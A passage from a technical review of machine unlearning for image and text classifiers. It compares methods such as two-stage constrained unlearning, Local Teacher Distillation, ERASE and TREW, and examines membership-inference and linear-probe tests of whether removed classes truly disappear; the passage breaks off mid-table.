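and after each step it adds $\mu(L_{\text{rem}} - L_{\text{rem}}^0)$ to the weight $\lambda$, which starts at zero. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to optimise under a constraint. With $\mu = 10$, a remote loss that is 0.05 too high adds 0.5 to $\lambda$. If the loss stays too high, $\lambda$ keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the gain from further forgetting. The developer therefore doesn't have to find a good fixed balance between the two aims.

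The first stage does not take the other fish into account, so after that stage alone the model labelled none of their test images correctly. This figure comes from a table whose two row labels seem to be swapped, but the accompanying text makes clear which result is which.

The second stage repairs the siblings by training on them while restricting how the weights can move. Ordinary gradient projection takes the direction that would reduce the sibling loss fastest and removes any part that would change the average loss on the forget set or the remote set. For small steps, the sibling loss then falls while both averages stay almost constant.

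Forget accuracy can still change when the average forget loss is held constant. Training on trout and sharks also lowers the loss on the aquarium fish that look most like them, so the loss on the others rises to keep the average steady. Suppose ten aquarium fish images each have a loss of 5. With 20 labels, the model can only label an image correctly if its loss is at most $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so it mislabels all ten. If two losses then drop to 0.1 and the other eight rise to 6.225, the average is still 5, but the model now labels two of the ten correctly. In the experiment, the model correctly labelled 18.9% of the removed training images and 14.3% of new aquarium fish images after plain projection.

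Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict the whole distribution of losses. They sort the forget losses from the end of the first stage, $a_1 \le \dots \le a_N$, and the current ones, $b_1 \le \dots \le b_N$, and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance between them:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

In the example above, the average loss stays the same, but $W_2$ rises from 0 to 2.45. The second stage replaces the forget loss in the projection with $(1-\alpha)L_f + \alpha W_2^2$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. It therefore opposes changes in the spread of the losses as well as in their average.

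The paper proves an upper limit on forget accuracy under this rule. If every forget image has a loss of at least $m$ after the first stage, and the second stage holds the new quantity exactly constant, then with 20 labels and $\alpha = 0.5$ the accuracy is at most $1/(m - \ln 20)^2$, which is 25% for $m = 5$ and 2% for $m = 10$. The limit is useful only if the first stage raises the loss on every image, because a single image with a low loss makes $m$ small. It also covers only the images in the forget set.

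Adding the extra term lowered accuracy on new aquarium fish from 14.3% to 2.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on the other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%. The separation into two stages matters less than Cheng and colleagues suggest when they call it crucial. A variant that protected the other fish along with everything else in the first stage scored 5.0% on new aquarium fish, 72.8% on the other fish and 84.1% on the other 95 classes. Compared with this variant, the full method scores about five points higher on the other fish and three points lower on the other 95 classes.

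A developer also needs to know which retained images are adjacent, and real data rarely comes with a list of superclasses. Cheng and colleagues tested an imprecise adjacent set by moving a random 20% of the remote images into it. In CIFAR-100, this added about 9,500 unrelated images to the 2,000 fish images. Accuracy on new images of aquarium fish rose only to 5.3%, and accuracy on the other fish was 81.4%. They also built an adjacent set without superclasses, using the 10% of retained images that most often appeared among the forget images' nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. They report similar results with this set.

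### Aiming for zero

Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible forget accuracy rather than agreement with a retrained model. The retrained model labels 38.4% of the removed aquarium fish as fish, so by the retraining standard their method's forget accuracy is 38 points too low. Plain projection, which they treat as a failure, is closer to the retrained model on both the removed images and the other fish.

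For a privacy request, the overshoot is a fault because it draws attention to what was removed (the Streisand effect). The unlearned model labels 78% of other fish correctly but only 2% of new aquarium fish. However, it does about as badly on new aquarium fish images as on the removed ones, unlike Bad Teacher on sea after 20 passes, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a particular photograph was in the forget set.

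Zero makes more sense when the developer wants to remove an ability. In the paper's opening example, an employee resigns and the company must remove them from the face recognition system that controls access to a building. If such a system only classifies people as "employee" or "stranger", a retrained version might still accept the former employee because they resemble a colleague. The company wants the system to refuse them even if a retrained version would let them in.

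A developer can also check for zero accuracy without a retrained model. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) notes that current unlearning objectives for language models have no explicit stopping criterion, and that applying the same effort to every example removes too much from some and too little from others. A target of zero provides a stopping criterion, but it still treats every example alike.

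If the aim is to remove an ability, accuracy on new examples matters more than accuracy on the removed ones, and the two can differ. Cheng and colleagues also tested a ViT on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where it had to forget older women without glasses, a subgroup of one class of women. After unlearning, the model correctly labelled 1.9% of the removed training photographs but 25.5% of new photographs from that subgroup. Accuracy on new photographs of the other women in the class fell from 89.9% to 75.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, where they removed dogs from a class of mammals, the results were closer to those on CIFAR-100, with 0% accuracy on the removed images and 3.1% on new dog images.

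Their text experiment shows who can be harmed when unlearning damages adjacent examples. They trained a classifier on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated toxic and harmless sentences about social groups, after relabelling every toxic sentence about LGBTQ people as harmless, and then tried to undo the effect of the wrong labels. The two-stage method cut agreement with the wrong labels from 85.1% to 12.0%, while retraining without those sentences cut it to 8.6%. But after unlearning, the classifier wrongly flagged 14.1% of new harmless sentences about LGBTQ people as toxic, up from 4.5%. Accuracy on the remote sentences fell by less than half a percentage point.

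### Harm grows with similarity

An image's superclass only roughly indicates whether it is at risk, since a trout may look more like an aquarium fish than a ray does. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) measured the risk for each image. They define collateral forgetting as harm to retained or new examples that a retrained model would still handle correctly, and call it localized because it is concentrated on examples whose features are close to those of the forget set.

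Their theory starts with linear regression. Suppose the developer deletes one example with features $x_f$ by gradient ascent. For a retained example with features $x_q$, the expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the training data and $c$ depends on the ascent steps and the deleted example but not on $x_q$. With features of length 1, an overlap of 0.8 gives 16 times as much excess error as an overlap of 0.2. This explains the pattern in a simple model but doesn't prove that deep networks follow the same formula.

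The paper also analyzes methods that put random labels on the forget set and train on the retain set at the same time. In its linear classifier, enough training on the whole retain set makes the model agree again with the retrained model on the retained training images, but the two can still give different outputs for new images near the forget set. A developer who checks only the siblings' training images could therefore miss the damage.

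Dolgova and Stich illustrated the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After they removed the digit 9, accuracy fell furthest below the reference on the digits whose features were closest to those of 9. Their main experiments used a ResNet-56 and CIFAR-100 with its 100 fine labels. They deleted half of the couch images, so the closest retained examples were the other 250 couches. All figures are percentages. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images.

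| Model | Deleted couches | All retained training images | Retained couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 47.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent left accuracy on the retained couches 33 points lower than retraining did. Those couches are only 0.5% of the retained training images, so this drop accounts for less than 0.2 points of the fall in overall accuracy. Influence unlearning ranked second on the usual four scores, although it mislabelled a quarter of the retained couches.

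The contrast was sharper when they deleted 90% of the couch images. On the usual scores, influence unlearning averaged 2.9 points from the reference, almost as close as Local Teacher Distillation at 2.7. But it correctly labelled only 17.6% of the couch images left in the training set, compared with 98.8% for the reference.

### Labels from a local teacher

Dolgova and Stich propose Local Teacher Distillation, which resembles Bad Teacher but replaces the untrained network with a better teacher. The ideal teacher would be the retrained model, which the method approximates near the forget set with a small network.

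1. It averages the original model's features over the deleted images and finds the 1,000 retained images whose features are most similar to that average. This is the support set.
2. It trains a ResNet-8, a much smaller network, on the support set with the true labels until training accuracy reaches 99%. This teacher never trains on the deleted images.
3. It runs the teacher on each deleted image, keeps the three largest probabilities and rescales them to add to one.
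4. It trains the original model on the retain set with the true labels and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities, giving the second loss twice the weight of the first.

The choice of support set makes a large difference. A teacher trained on the nearest retained images labelled 47.9% of the deleted couches as couches, close to the reference's 47.4%. The figure was 0.3% for a teacher trained on random retained images and 0% for one trained on the most distant images. The nearest images include other couches and the objects most easily confused with them, so the small network has to learn much the same distinctions as a retrained model.

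The teacher also has to learn from the raw pixels. When Dolgova and Stich trained a classifier on the original model's features instead, it correctly labelled 98.5% of the deleted couch images, because those features already reflected training on them.

The repair is incomplete. After 90% of the couches were deleted, Local Teacher Distillation labelled 75.6% of the remaining ones correctly, 23 points below the reference. It was not always the closest method to the reference on the affected class either. When half of the apples were deleted, AMUN came slightly closer on apples, with an average gap of 3.7 points against 4.5. These tests leave some images of the affected class in the retain set. Removing every aquarium fish would be a harder test, because a local teacher would have only the siblings and other lookalikes to learn from.

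### Editing the picture instead of the model

*On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, by Kushal Chakrabarti and Mayank Baranwal, presents ERASE, a method that protects the sibling classes by altering the picture before the model labels it, without changing any weights.

For each sub-class, ERASE first works out which pixel changes would raise the model's loss. It records the direction of the change for every pixel as plus or minus one and averages these over the training images. Write $\delta_f$ for the resulting pattern for the removed sub-class and $\delta_r$ for the combined pattern for its siblings, both scaled to length 1. A picture $x$ then becomes

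$$x' = x + \|x\|\,(\epsilon_f\,\delta_f - \epsilon_r\,\delta_r)$$

Adding the first pattern should raise the loss on the removed sub-class, and subtracting the second should lower it on the siblings. The method learns only the two strengths, $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_r$. The model first labels the original picture. If that label is the target superclass, ERASE edits the picture and the model labels it again; otherwise, the first label is kept.

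The table gives test accuracy in percent for a 20-class ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The figures appear to be averages over all the sub-classes, since the original model has the same score in every column.

| Model | Removed sub-class | Siblings | All retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 27.4 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 25.8 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
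| DELETE | 18.4 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| ERASE | 28.5 | 76.0 | 81.7 |

Gradient ascent with retain-set training forgets slightly more than ERASE here and also does better on the siblings. ERASE leads only on the overall average, by half a point. On a ViT, that lead grows to 3.3 points, but ERASE is still behind on forgetting and the siblings. ERASE does better on Tiny ImageNet, where it scored 68.8% on the siblings and 82.8% overall, against 65.4% and 67.5% for gradient ascent with retain-set training.

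ERASE forgot much less on data other than images. After unlearning, the model still correctly labelled 71% of the removed examples in a set of brain recordings from epilepsy research, and 76% in movement data from wearable sensors, where the task was to forget one person's walking or sitting.

ERASE almost guarantees a high overall average. It never edits a picture that the model places outside the target superclass, so correct labels there cannot change. By the same arithmetic as for the fish, the siblings' fall of 6.8 points should lower the overall average by about 0.3 points. The published fall is 1.1 points, so the evaluation probably departed from the stated rule.

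Chakrabarti and Baranwal acknowledge that the frozen weights may still encode the removed data, and that an attacker with access to the weights might recover it. Anyone who has the model can also skip the editing step and get the original answers. This makes it hard to accept their description of ERASE as regulation-compliant data removal, at least when the request is to delete a person's influence on the model itself. ERASE is close to a sub-class version of blocking the rocket logit. It scores within two points of Bad Teacher on both the removed sub-class and the siblings, so scoring the siblings separately still can't show whether a method has removed anything from the model.

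## Detecting a removed class through the class most like it

Sibling accuracy measures how a model labels pictures of the classes it should keep. Pictures of the removed class can also be informative, even when the model never gives them their old label. A 100-class model with zero forget accuracy on rockets still spreads its probability over the 99 other labels, and forget accuracy doesn't measure that distribution.

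Retrained models tend to label images of a removed class as similar classes, as in the truck test by Khalil and colleagues. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, found that a network labelled many cats as dogs after it was retrained without the cat class. If an unlearned model spreads cats across all the other labels, an outsider can tell it from a retrained one.

### Comparing whole outputs

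Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, considered classifiers in which all the images in a class belong to one person, as in face recognition. They defined "weak unlearning" as matching the distribution of a retrained model's outputs, but not of its weights. To test it, they trained 100 networks on all of CIFAR-10 and 100 without airplanes, then removed the airplane output from the first 100. They trained an attack classifier on the logits of 70 networks from each group. It identified the right group about 80% of the time when airplane pictures were run through the remaining networks, compared with 50% for guessing.

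Their repair, normalisation, reduced this to 57%. Cutting the output leaves the nine remaining logits unusually low on airplanes, so normalisation adds the same amount to all nine logits of a picture. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the repair doesn't change the probabilities or the label. Someone who sees only probabilities couldn't tell the repaired networks from the unrepaired ones, so anyone who claims that two models' outputs match has to specify which outputs they mean.

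Other papers measure the distance between outputs directly. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, and *SUPREME* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *MPRU* (2025) sets separate limits on the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the forget set and the retain set. Suppose a retrained model classifies a picture of an automobile as a truck with 70% probability, a ship with 22% and an airplane with 8%, while an unlearned model gives 40%, 40% and 20%. Both have zero forget accuracy, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the unlearned output from the retrained one is 0.19.

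Such a figure needs a baseline, because two retrained models also differ. Using another measure, Baumhauer and colleagues found a distance of 0.015 between two batches of retrained networks. The distance from retrained networks was 0.115 after cutting the output and 0.038 after normalisation.

### How the nearest-class attack works

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) reduce the comparison to a single remaining class in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, first released as *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*. Their class membership inference attack (CMIA) starts from a game. A challenger trains one model on all the data, then unlearns a class from it, and trains a second model without that class. The challenger picks one of the two models by coin flip and gives it to an adversary, along with the name of the class. The adversary wins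 by working out whether the model's original training data included the class.

In the main experiments, the adversary uses the retained training data to produce three retrained models. When automobiles are the removed class, the attack goes as follows.

1. The adversary picks a remaining class, such as truck, and runs a retrained model on test images of all the remaining classes, recording the truck logit each time.
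2. The adversary trains a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other images using only that number. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, suggests a support vector machine, which with a single input can amount to a cut-off.
3. The adversary applies the classifier to test images of automobiles and records the share that it classifies as trucks.
4. The adversary repeats this for every remaining class and averages over the three retrained models. The class with the highest share is the nearest class. For automobiles it is truck, at 90.1%.
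5. The adversary trains a new classifier on the truck logits of the model under test and applies it to the automobiles. A share far from 90.1% suggests that the model is an unlearned one.

The published score is the share in the last step, which doesn't measure how often an adversary would win the game. Still, the three retrained models varied by only about one point on automobiles, so a ten-point gap would be easy to notice.

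The paper describes the attack as using probabilities, but its formulas use logits. A method that lowered every logit on automobile pictures by the same amount would therefore score worse without changing any probability. Baumhauer and colleagues corrected the same kind of shift.

### Results by method

The table gives the nearest-class score in percent for one removed class from each of three datasets, all with ResNet18. The last two columns give results from older attacks on CIFAR-10. The first, from Kodge and colleagues, counts removed training images judged to be non-members. The second, U-LiRA, is trained to tell the outputs of unlearned models from those of retrained ones, using several of each, so 50% is ideal.

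L1-sparse prunes weights to make unlearning easier, and Boundary Unlearning shifts the model's decision boundary. The method from Kodge and colleagues suppresses features specific to the removed class. SCAR uses unrelated images instead of the retain set, and L2UL uses only the model and the forget images. TREW is the repair that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose.

| Model | MNIST, digit 8 (nearest: 3) | CIFAR-10, automobile (truck) | CIFAR-100, beaver (shrew) | Judged non-members | U-LiRA |
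|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 74.6 | 90.1 | 74.9 | 100 | 50 (ideal) |
| Fine-tuning | 58.7 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 96.5 | 72.6 |
| SCAR | 44.3 | 56.1 | 44.8 | 95.9 | 92.4 |
| Kodge and colleagues | 49.6 | 52.2 | 39.2 | 97.2 | 79.3 |
| Random labelling | 46.1 | 35.2 | 11.1 | 95.0 | 96.8 |
| L2UL | 33.4 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 94.6 | 85.7 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 9.2 | 21.5 | 13.7 | 85.9 | 81.1 |
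| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 96.7 | 84.5 |
| L1-sparse | 5.4 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 100 | 98.3 |
| SCRUB | 8.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 85.0 | 71.9 |
| SalUn | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 96.3 | 97.5 |
| TREW | 71.3 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 71.1 |

L1-sparse matches the reference exactly on the older membership attack, but its nearest-class score on automobiles is 79 points too low. The older attack uses only the model's confidence in the removed label. Once that confidence is near zero, the attack classifies almost every removed image as a non-member, whatever the model does with the other labels.

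Fine-tuning comes closest to the reference among the existing methods. It gives the removed images no new target, so the model's predictions for them can drift towards the classes they resemble. Random labelling and SalUn train the model to give automobiles arbitrary labels, which probably explains much of their gap from the reference. However, fine-tuning's retain accuracy, averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, was 85.6%, compared with 94.8% for retraining.

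The attacks often give conflicting results. SCRUB almost ties with TREW on U-LiRA but is 74 points below it on the nearest-class score for automobiles. SCAR does fairly well on the nearest-class score but is easy to detect with U-LiRA. Even the older attack gives inconsistent results across papers. Kodge and colleagues reported a score of 0 for SCRUB on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, while the later paper reports 85.0.

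Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tested a weaker adversary. They split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two parts, trained the original model on one and used the other to train the adversary's single retrained model. That model scored 83.1% on automobiles, compared with 66.8% for fine-tuning, 55.2% for SCAR and 2.1% for SalUn, so the attack doesn't depend on having the developer's training data. It does need pictures of the removed class, as well as the model's numerical outputs, which a service that returns only a label wouldn't provide.

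### How Tilted ReWeighting works

Tilted ReWeighting, or TREW, gives the model a target for each forget image that imitates a retrained model's output. Let $p_k$ be the original model's probability for class $k$ on that image, and let $u$ be the removed class. The method first sets the removed class to zero and rescales the rest:

$$r_u = 0, \qquad r_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_u} \ \text{ for every other class } k$$

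It then raises the classes most similar to the removed one:

$$q_k = \frac{r_k\, e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j \neq u} r_j\, e^{\beta s_j}}$$

$s_k$ is the similarity of class $k$ to the removed class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. To get the similarities, the method compares the directions of the classes' weight vectors in the original model's last layer and converts the results into scores that add to one. It then fine-tunes the model for ten passes, using the true labels as targets on the retain set and the probabilities $q_k$ as targets on the forget set.

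Suppose the original model gives an automobile picture 90% for automobile, 4% for truck, 4% for ship and 2% for airplane. Removing automobile and rescaling gives 40% truck, 40% ship and 20% airplane. If their similarity scores are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and $\beta = 10$, the tilt multiplies these probabilities by $e^{4.0}$, $e^{3.3}$ and $e^{2.7}$, or about 54.6, 27.1 and 14.9. Rescaling again gives a target of 61% truck, 30% ship and 8% airplane. If a retrained model gives 70%, 22% and 8%, as in the earlier example, the tilt reduces the divergence from 0.19 to 0.02.

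Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that, among all outputs with the same average similarity to the removed class, the tilted one is closest to the original model's output. They also prove that a small enough positive $\beta$ brings the target closer to the retrained model's output than rescaling alone does, provided the retrained model's output puts more weight on similar classes than the rescaled output does. If it doesn't, a positive tilt moves the target further away. Both results concern the target, which the fine-tuned model may not reach.

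### The measured gain

The next table shows the effect of $\beta$ when removing automobiles from CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Nearest-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.6 | 90.1 |
| TREW, $\beta = 0$ | 94.4 | 47.2 |
| TREW, $\beta = 5$ | 94.4 | 76.1 |
| TREW, $\beta = 10$ | 94.3 | 82.1 |
| TREW, $\beta = 15$ | 93.8 | 87.8 |
| TREW, $\beta = 20$ | 77.7 | 98.6 |

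With $\beta = 0$, the target is the original output with one class blocked. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* uses the same target and argues for preserving the relative sizes of the other outputs because they contain useful knowledge. But a retrained model has different relative sizes, and the score of 47.2% is well below that of plain fine-tuning.

The paper describes the score at $\beta = 20$ as stronger robustness, although it overshoots the reference by 8.5 points and retain accuracy collapses. The score is closest to the reference at $\beta = 15$. The researchers used $\beta = 10$ for every dataset, and TREW still came within 3.5 points of the reference on the digit 8 and on beavers. A developer could therefore use TREW without a retrained model, although checking the result with the attack requires one.

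The tilt at $\beta = 10$ is mild. It gives the truck class 15% of the total weight, compared with 11% if all nine classes were weighted equally. Yet the score rises from 47% to 82%, probably because many automobile images were just below the cut-off. The score is therefore a poor measure of how far apart two output distributions are.

According to the paper's abstract, TREW reduces the gap to retrained models by 46% on the nearest-class attack and 19% on U-LiRA, compared with the best existing method for each. The 46% figure fits the earlier scores in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, but the current automobile scores give 52%. The 19% figure comes from a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers and scores 67.7% on U-LiRA. Full TREW's U-LiRA gap is only about 4% smaller than SCRUB's.

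### How far the repair goes

TREW pushes removed images towards similar classes, which is what the nearest-class attack measures, so its high score on that attack is partly a result of its design. U-LiRA is a more independent test, and it still identifies TREW's outputs correctly 71% of the time. The averages can also hide differences between classes. TREW averages 95.8% over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the reference averages 95.3%, but the standard deviations are 14 and 11 points, and on automobiles TREW is 6.5 points too low.

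Matching outputs are also weak evidence about the weights. Baumhauer and colleagues point out that a developer could satisfy their definition by keeping the old model but answering every query with a new one trained without the deleted data. An unlearned model's weights may likewise hold information that its outputs don't show, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) looks for it in the internal features. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) trains the model further and uses the speed of learning to tell an unlearned class from one that the model never trained on. TREW's targets don't protect against that.

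Moving images towards the nearest class could also harm that class. When Kodge and colleagues removed cats with their method, dogs were the only other class on which accuracy fell. When the method had no dog images, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points, whereas leaving out any other class lowered accuracy on that class by at most 1.7 points. The TREW results give only average retain accuracy, which could hide similar damage to trucks.

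The attack works best when the removed class has a close neighbour among the remaining labels. If a retrained model gave no class more than 10% of the removed images, a method that scattered them evenly would look almost the same as retraining. CIFAR-100 makes a close neighbour likely because each superclass contains five related classes, but the nearest class may be in another superclass. Shrew, for example, belongs to "small mammals", while beaver belongs to "aquatic mammals" with dolphins and whales. A class may also have several neighbours. After TREW removed willow trees, the model labelled 25% of them as palm trees, 17% as forest and 14% as oak trees, so an attack that checks only one of these classes would miss errors in the other two.

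The evidence from CIFAR-100 is also thin. The comparison with retrained models covers only one class, beavers, with 100 test images. The paper reports scores for removing classes one after another, which fell from 96.3% for one class to 87.1% for ten, but it gives no scores from retrained models for those classes.

Neither the attack nor the repair applies directly to the 20-class model. TREW sets the probability of the removed label to zero. This would be wrong for images of babies, because a model retrained without them still labels most of them as people.

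## Recovering a removed class from hidden features

An image classifier's last layer computes the logits from the image's features, the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce. A ResNet18 has 512 features, so in a CIFAR-10 model the last layer reduces 512 numbers to 10 and ignores at least 502 independent directions in which features can differ. *Erased, but Not Gone* uses this to prove that two models can agree on every output and still have different features. Adding a vector in one of the ignored directions to the features of every removed image changes the features but not the logits. A method such as TREW can therefore bring a model's outputs close to a retrained model's without doing the same for its features.

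Researchers usually examine features with a linear probe. They freeze the network, replace its last layer and train the new layer with the true labels of every class, including the removed one. If the new layer labels pictures of the removed class correctly, the features still separate that class from the others.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports this test on seven unlearning methods. After SalUn removed one CIFAR-100 class from a ResNet18, the model labelled none of that class's test images correctly. A probe on the same model labelled 77.8% of them correctly, compared with 75.0% for a probe on the original model. The paper concludes that such methods mostly suppress the output and leave the class in the features. But a probe on a model retrained without the class scored even higher, at 85.2%.

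### The retrained control

The retrained network has no memory of the removed class because it never trained on it. It learned to detect general features such as fur, edges and round outlines from the other 99 classes, and the probe learned from labelled examples how to combine those features to recognise the removed class. A high probe score can therefore come from general visual features, memory of the class, or both. By the standard of Golatkar and colleagues, forgetting only has to remove the memory, so the relevant figure is the difference in probe score between an unlearned model and the retrained control.

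The first row of the table gives the control's probe accuracy on the removed classes in percent. The other rows give each model's difference from the control in percentage points.

| Model | One CIFAR-100 class | Ten CIFAR-100 classes | One CIFAR-10 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 85.2 | 60.9 | 77.4 |
| Original | −10.2 | +15.0 | +16.7 |
| Random labelling | −6.2 | +11.1 | +15.1 |
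| SalUn | −7.4 | +11.7 | +15.2 |
| Fine-tuning | −11.4 | +13.6 | +12.4 |
| UNSIR | −11.6 | +6.7 | +7.9 |
| SCRUB | −12.8 | +6.0 | −2.6 |
| NegGrad+ | −18.0 | +1.4 | −10.3 |
| Kodge and colleagues | −18.2 | +13.1 | −15.6 |

With one CIFAR-100 class removed, every method scores below the control, but so does the original model, which trained on that class. A score below the control therefore doesn't show that a method has removed what the model learned about the class. The figures are also rough, because they cover only five classes with 100 test images each, and SalUn's scores had a standard deviation of 16 points across classes.

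The control's 85.2% probably overstates how well its features separate the removed class. The network fitted the training images of the 99 retained classes, so their features are likely to cluster more tightly than those of new images. It was not trained on the removed class's images, so the probe may have learned to assign that label too readily. Accuracy on the retained test images was 76.0% with the network's own last layer and 74.1% with the probe, a loss of about 190 images. If half of those received the removed label, the probe applied that label wrongly more often than correctly, and forget accuracy counts only the correct identifications.

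For the ten-class test, the researchers removed two complete superclasses at a time, so the retrained network lost the sibling classes as well. Its probe accuracy fell to 60.9%, compared with 75.9% for the original model. This gap leaves room to detect memory of the removed classes, and every method scored above the retrained network. Two methods had clearly failed even without the probe, since fine-tuning still labelled 65% of the removed images correctly and the method from Kodge and colleagues 56%. Random labelling and SalUn are better evidence for the paper's claim, because their forget accuracy was practically zero but their probe accuracy was more than 11 points above the retrained network's. The difference was about 15 points on CIFAR-10, where the averages cover all ten classes and the results varied much less between classes.

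The researchers also used the nearest-centre rule, a test that requires no training. It averages the features of each class and gives each image the label of the class with the closest average. All figures are percentages of removed-class images labelled correctly.

| Model | One CIFAR-100 class | Ten CIFAR-100 classes | One CIFAR-10 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0 | 75.7 | 94.0 |
| Retrained control | 70.4 | 43.2 | 47.1 |
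| Random labelling | 87.2 | 62.2 | 80.3 |
| SalUn | 85.6 | 63.3 | 93.7 |
| SCRUB | 72.4 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 41.4 | 41.2 | 52.0 |

On one CIFAR-100 class, SalUn scores 15 points above the control in this test, compared with 7 points below it in the probe test. Random labelling and SalUn also score above the original model on that class, which leftover knowledge can't explain. Random labels train the network towards the same uncertain output for every removed image, and the network may produce that output by giving those images similar features. If so, the test partly detects an effect of the unlearning itself.

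When a network starts with good general features, a probe scores almost as well on the retrained control as on the original model. The researchers repeated the test on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, the probe scored 97.7% on the control, half a percentage point below the original. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, it scored 87.8% on the control, 88.2% on the SalUn model and 90.1% on the original.

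### Neural collapse

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* explains its results with neural collapse, a pattern that features tend to form late in training. The features of the training images in each class shrink towards their average, the class mean. The class means lie at equal distances from their common centre, in directions as far apart as possible, which is 120 degrees for three classes. Each class's weight vector in the last layer lines up with its class mean, and the model gives each image the label of the nearest mean.

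To measure how well weights and features line up, the researchers compare their directions. Let $w_k$ be the weight vector of class $k$, $\mu_k$ its class mean and $\mu_G$ the average of all the class means:

$$\mathcal{NC}_3 = \left\| \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\|\mu_k - \mu_G\|} \right\|$$

The distance is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, it stayed about the same for the retained classes and grew for the removed class. The paper calls this feature-classifier misalignment.

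It also proves that this can happen without the features changing. The proof assumes that the model has fully collapsed, that its class means stay fixed, and that a developer combines gradient ascent on one class with training on the rest. At the optimum, the removed class's weight vector points directly away from that class's mean, and every other weight vector has a small added component towards that mean.

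In an example with three classes, the feature means are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the first class is removed. Unlearning might change the first class's weight vector from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0), and set each of the other weight vectors to 0.8 times its own class mean plus 0.3 times the removed class's mean. A removed image at (1, 0) then gets logits of −0.5, −0.1 and −0.1, so it loses its old label. An image at the second class's mean gets 0.25, 0.65 and −0.55 and keeps its correct label. The features haven't changed, so resetting the first weight vector to (1, 0) gives the removed image a logit of 1 and restores its old label.

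The proof covers only training images, whose features lie exactly on their class means under full collapse. It also assumes the features stay fixed, which is close to what the researchers want to show about real unlearning methods. The experiments are therefore more important evidence than the proof.

### Training only the last layer

In one experiment, the researchers froze the features and let each method change only the last layer. The table shows the results, in percent, for one CIFAR-100 class.

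| Method | Retain, whole network | Forget, whole network | Retain, last layer only | Forget, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 74.1 | 53.2 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 69.9 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| Random labelling | 72.3 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 0.2 |
| SalUn | 73.0 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 73.7 | 0.2 | 74.0 | 5.0 |
| UNSIR | 73.8 | 3.8 | 74.6 | 0.0 |
| Kodge and colleagues | 71.1 | 0.0 | 73.5 | 2.6 |

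Training only the last layer brought forget accuracy to 5% or less for every method, and for six of the seven it preserved retain accuracy better than training the whole network. These models have exactly the same features as the original, so a probe would recover just as much from them. Last-layer unlearning is a trained version of blocking the rocket logit, and it scores equally well.

The pattern mostly held for ten classes, with two exceptions. Last-layer NegGrad+ reduced retain accuracy to 66.9%, and the method from Kodge and colleagues still left half of the removed images correctly labelled.

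The experiment shows that a method can get these scores by changing only the last layer, but it doesn't show that the whole-network versions work this way. Applying NegGrad+ to the whole network lowered the nearest-centre score for the removed class from 75.0% to 41.4%, so it clearly changed the features.

### Tying the last layer to the class means

The researchers' proposed repair prevents the last layer from turning away from the features. Before each pass over the data, it computes the mean features of every class, including the removed one, subtracts their common centre, scales the results to length 1 and uses them as the last layer's weights. These weights stay frozen during the pass, so the unlearning method can lower its forget accuracy only by changing the features. After the pass, the repair rebuilds the last layer from the new features.

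The table gives the percentage of removed-class images labelled correctly by each model's own last layer ("output") and by a probe.

| Model | One CIFAR-100 class, output | Probe | Ten CIFAR-100 classes, output | Probe | One CIFAR-10 class, output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 0.0 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 77.4 |
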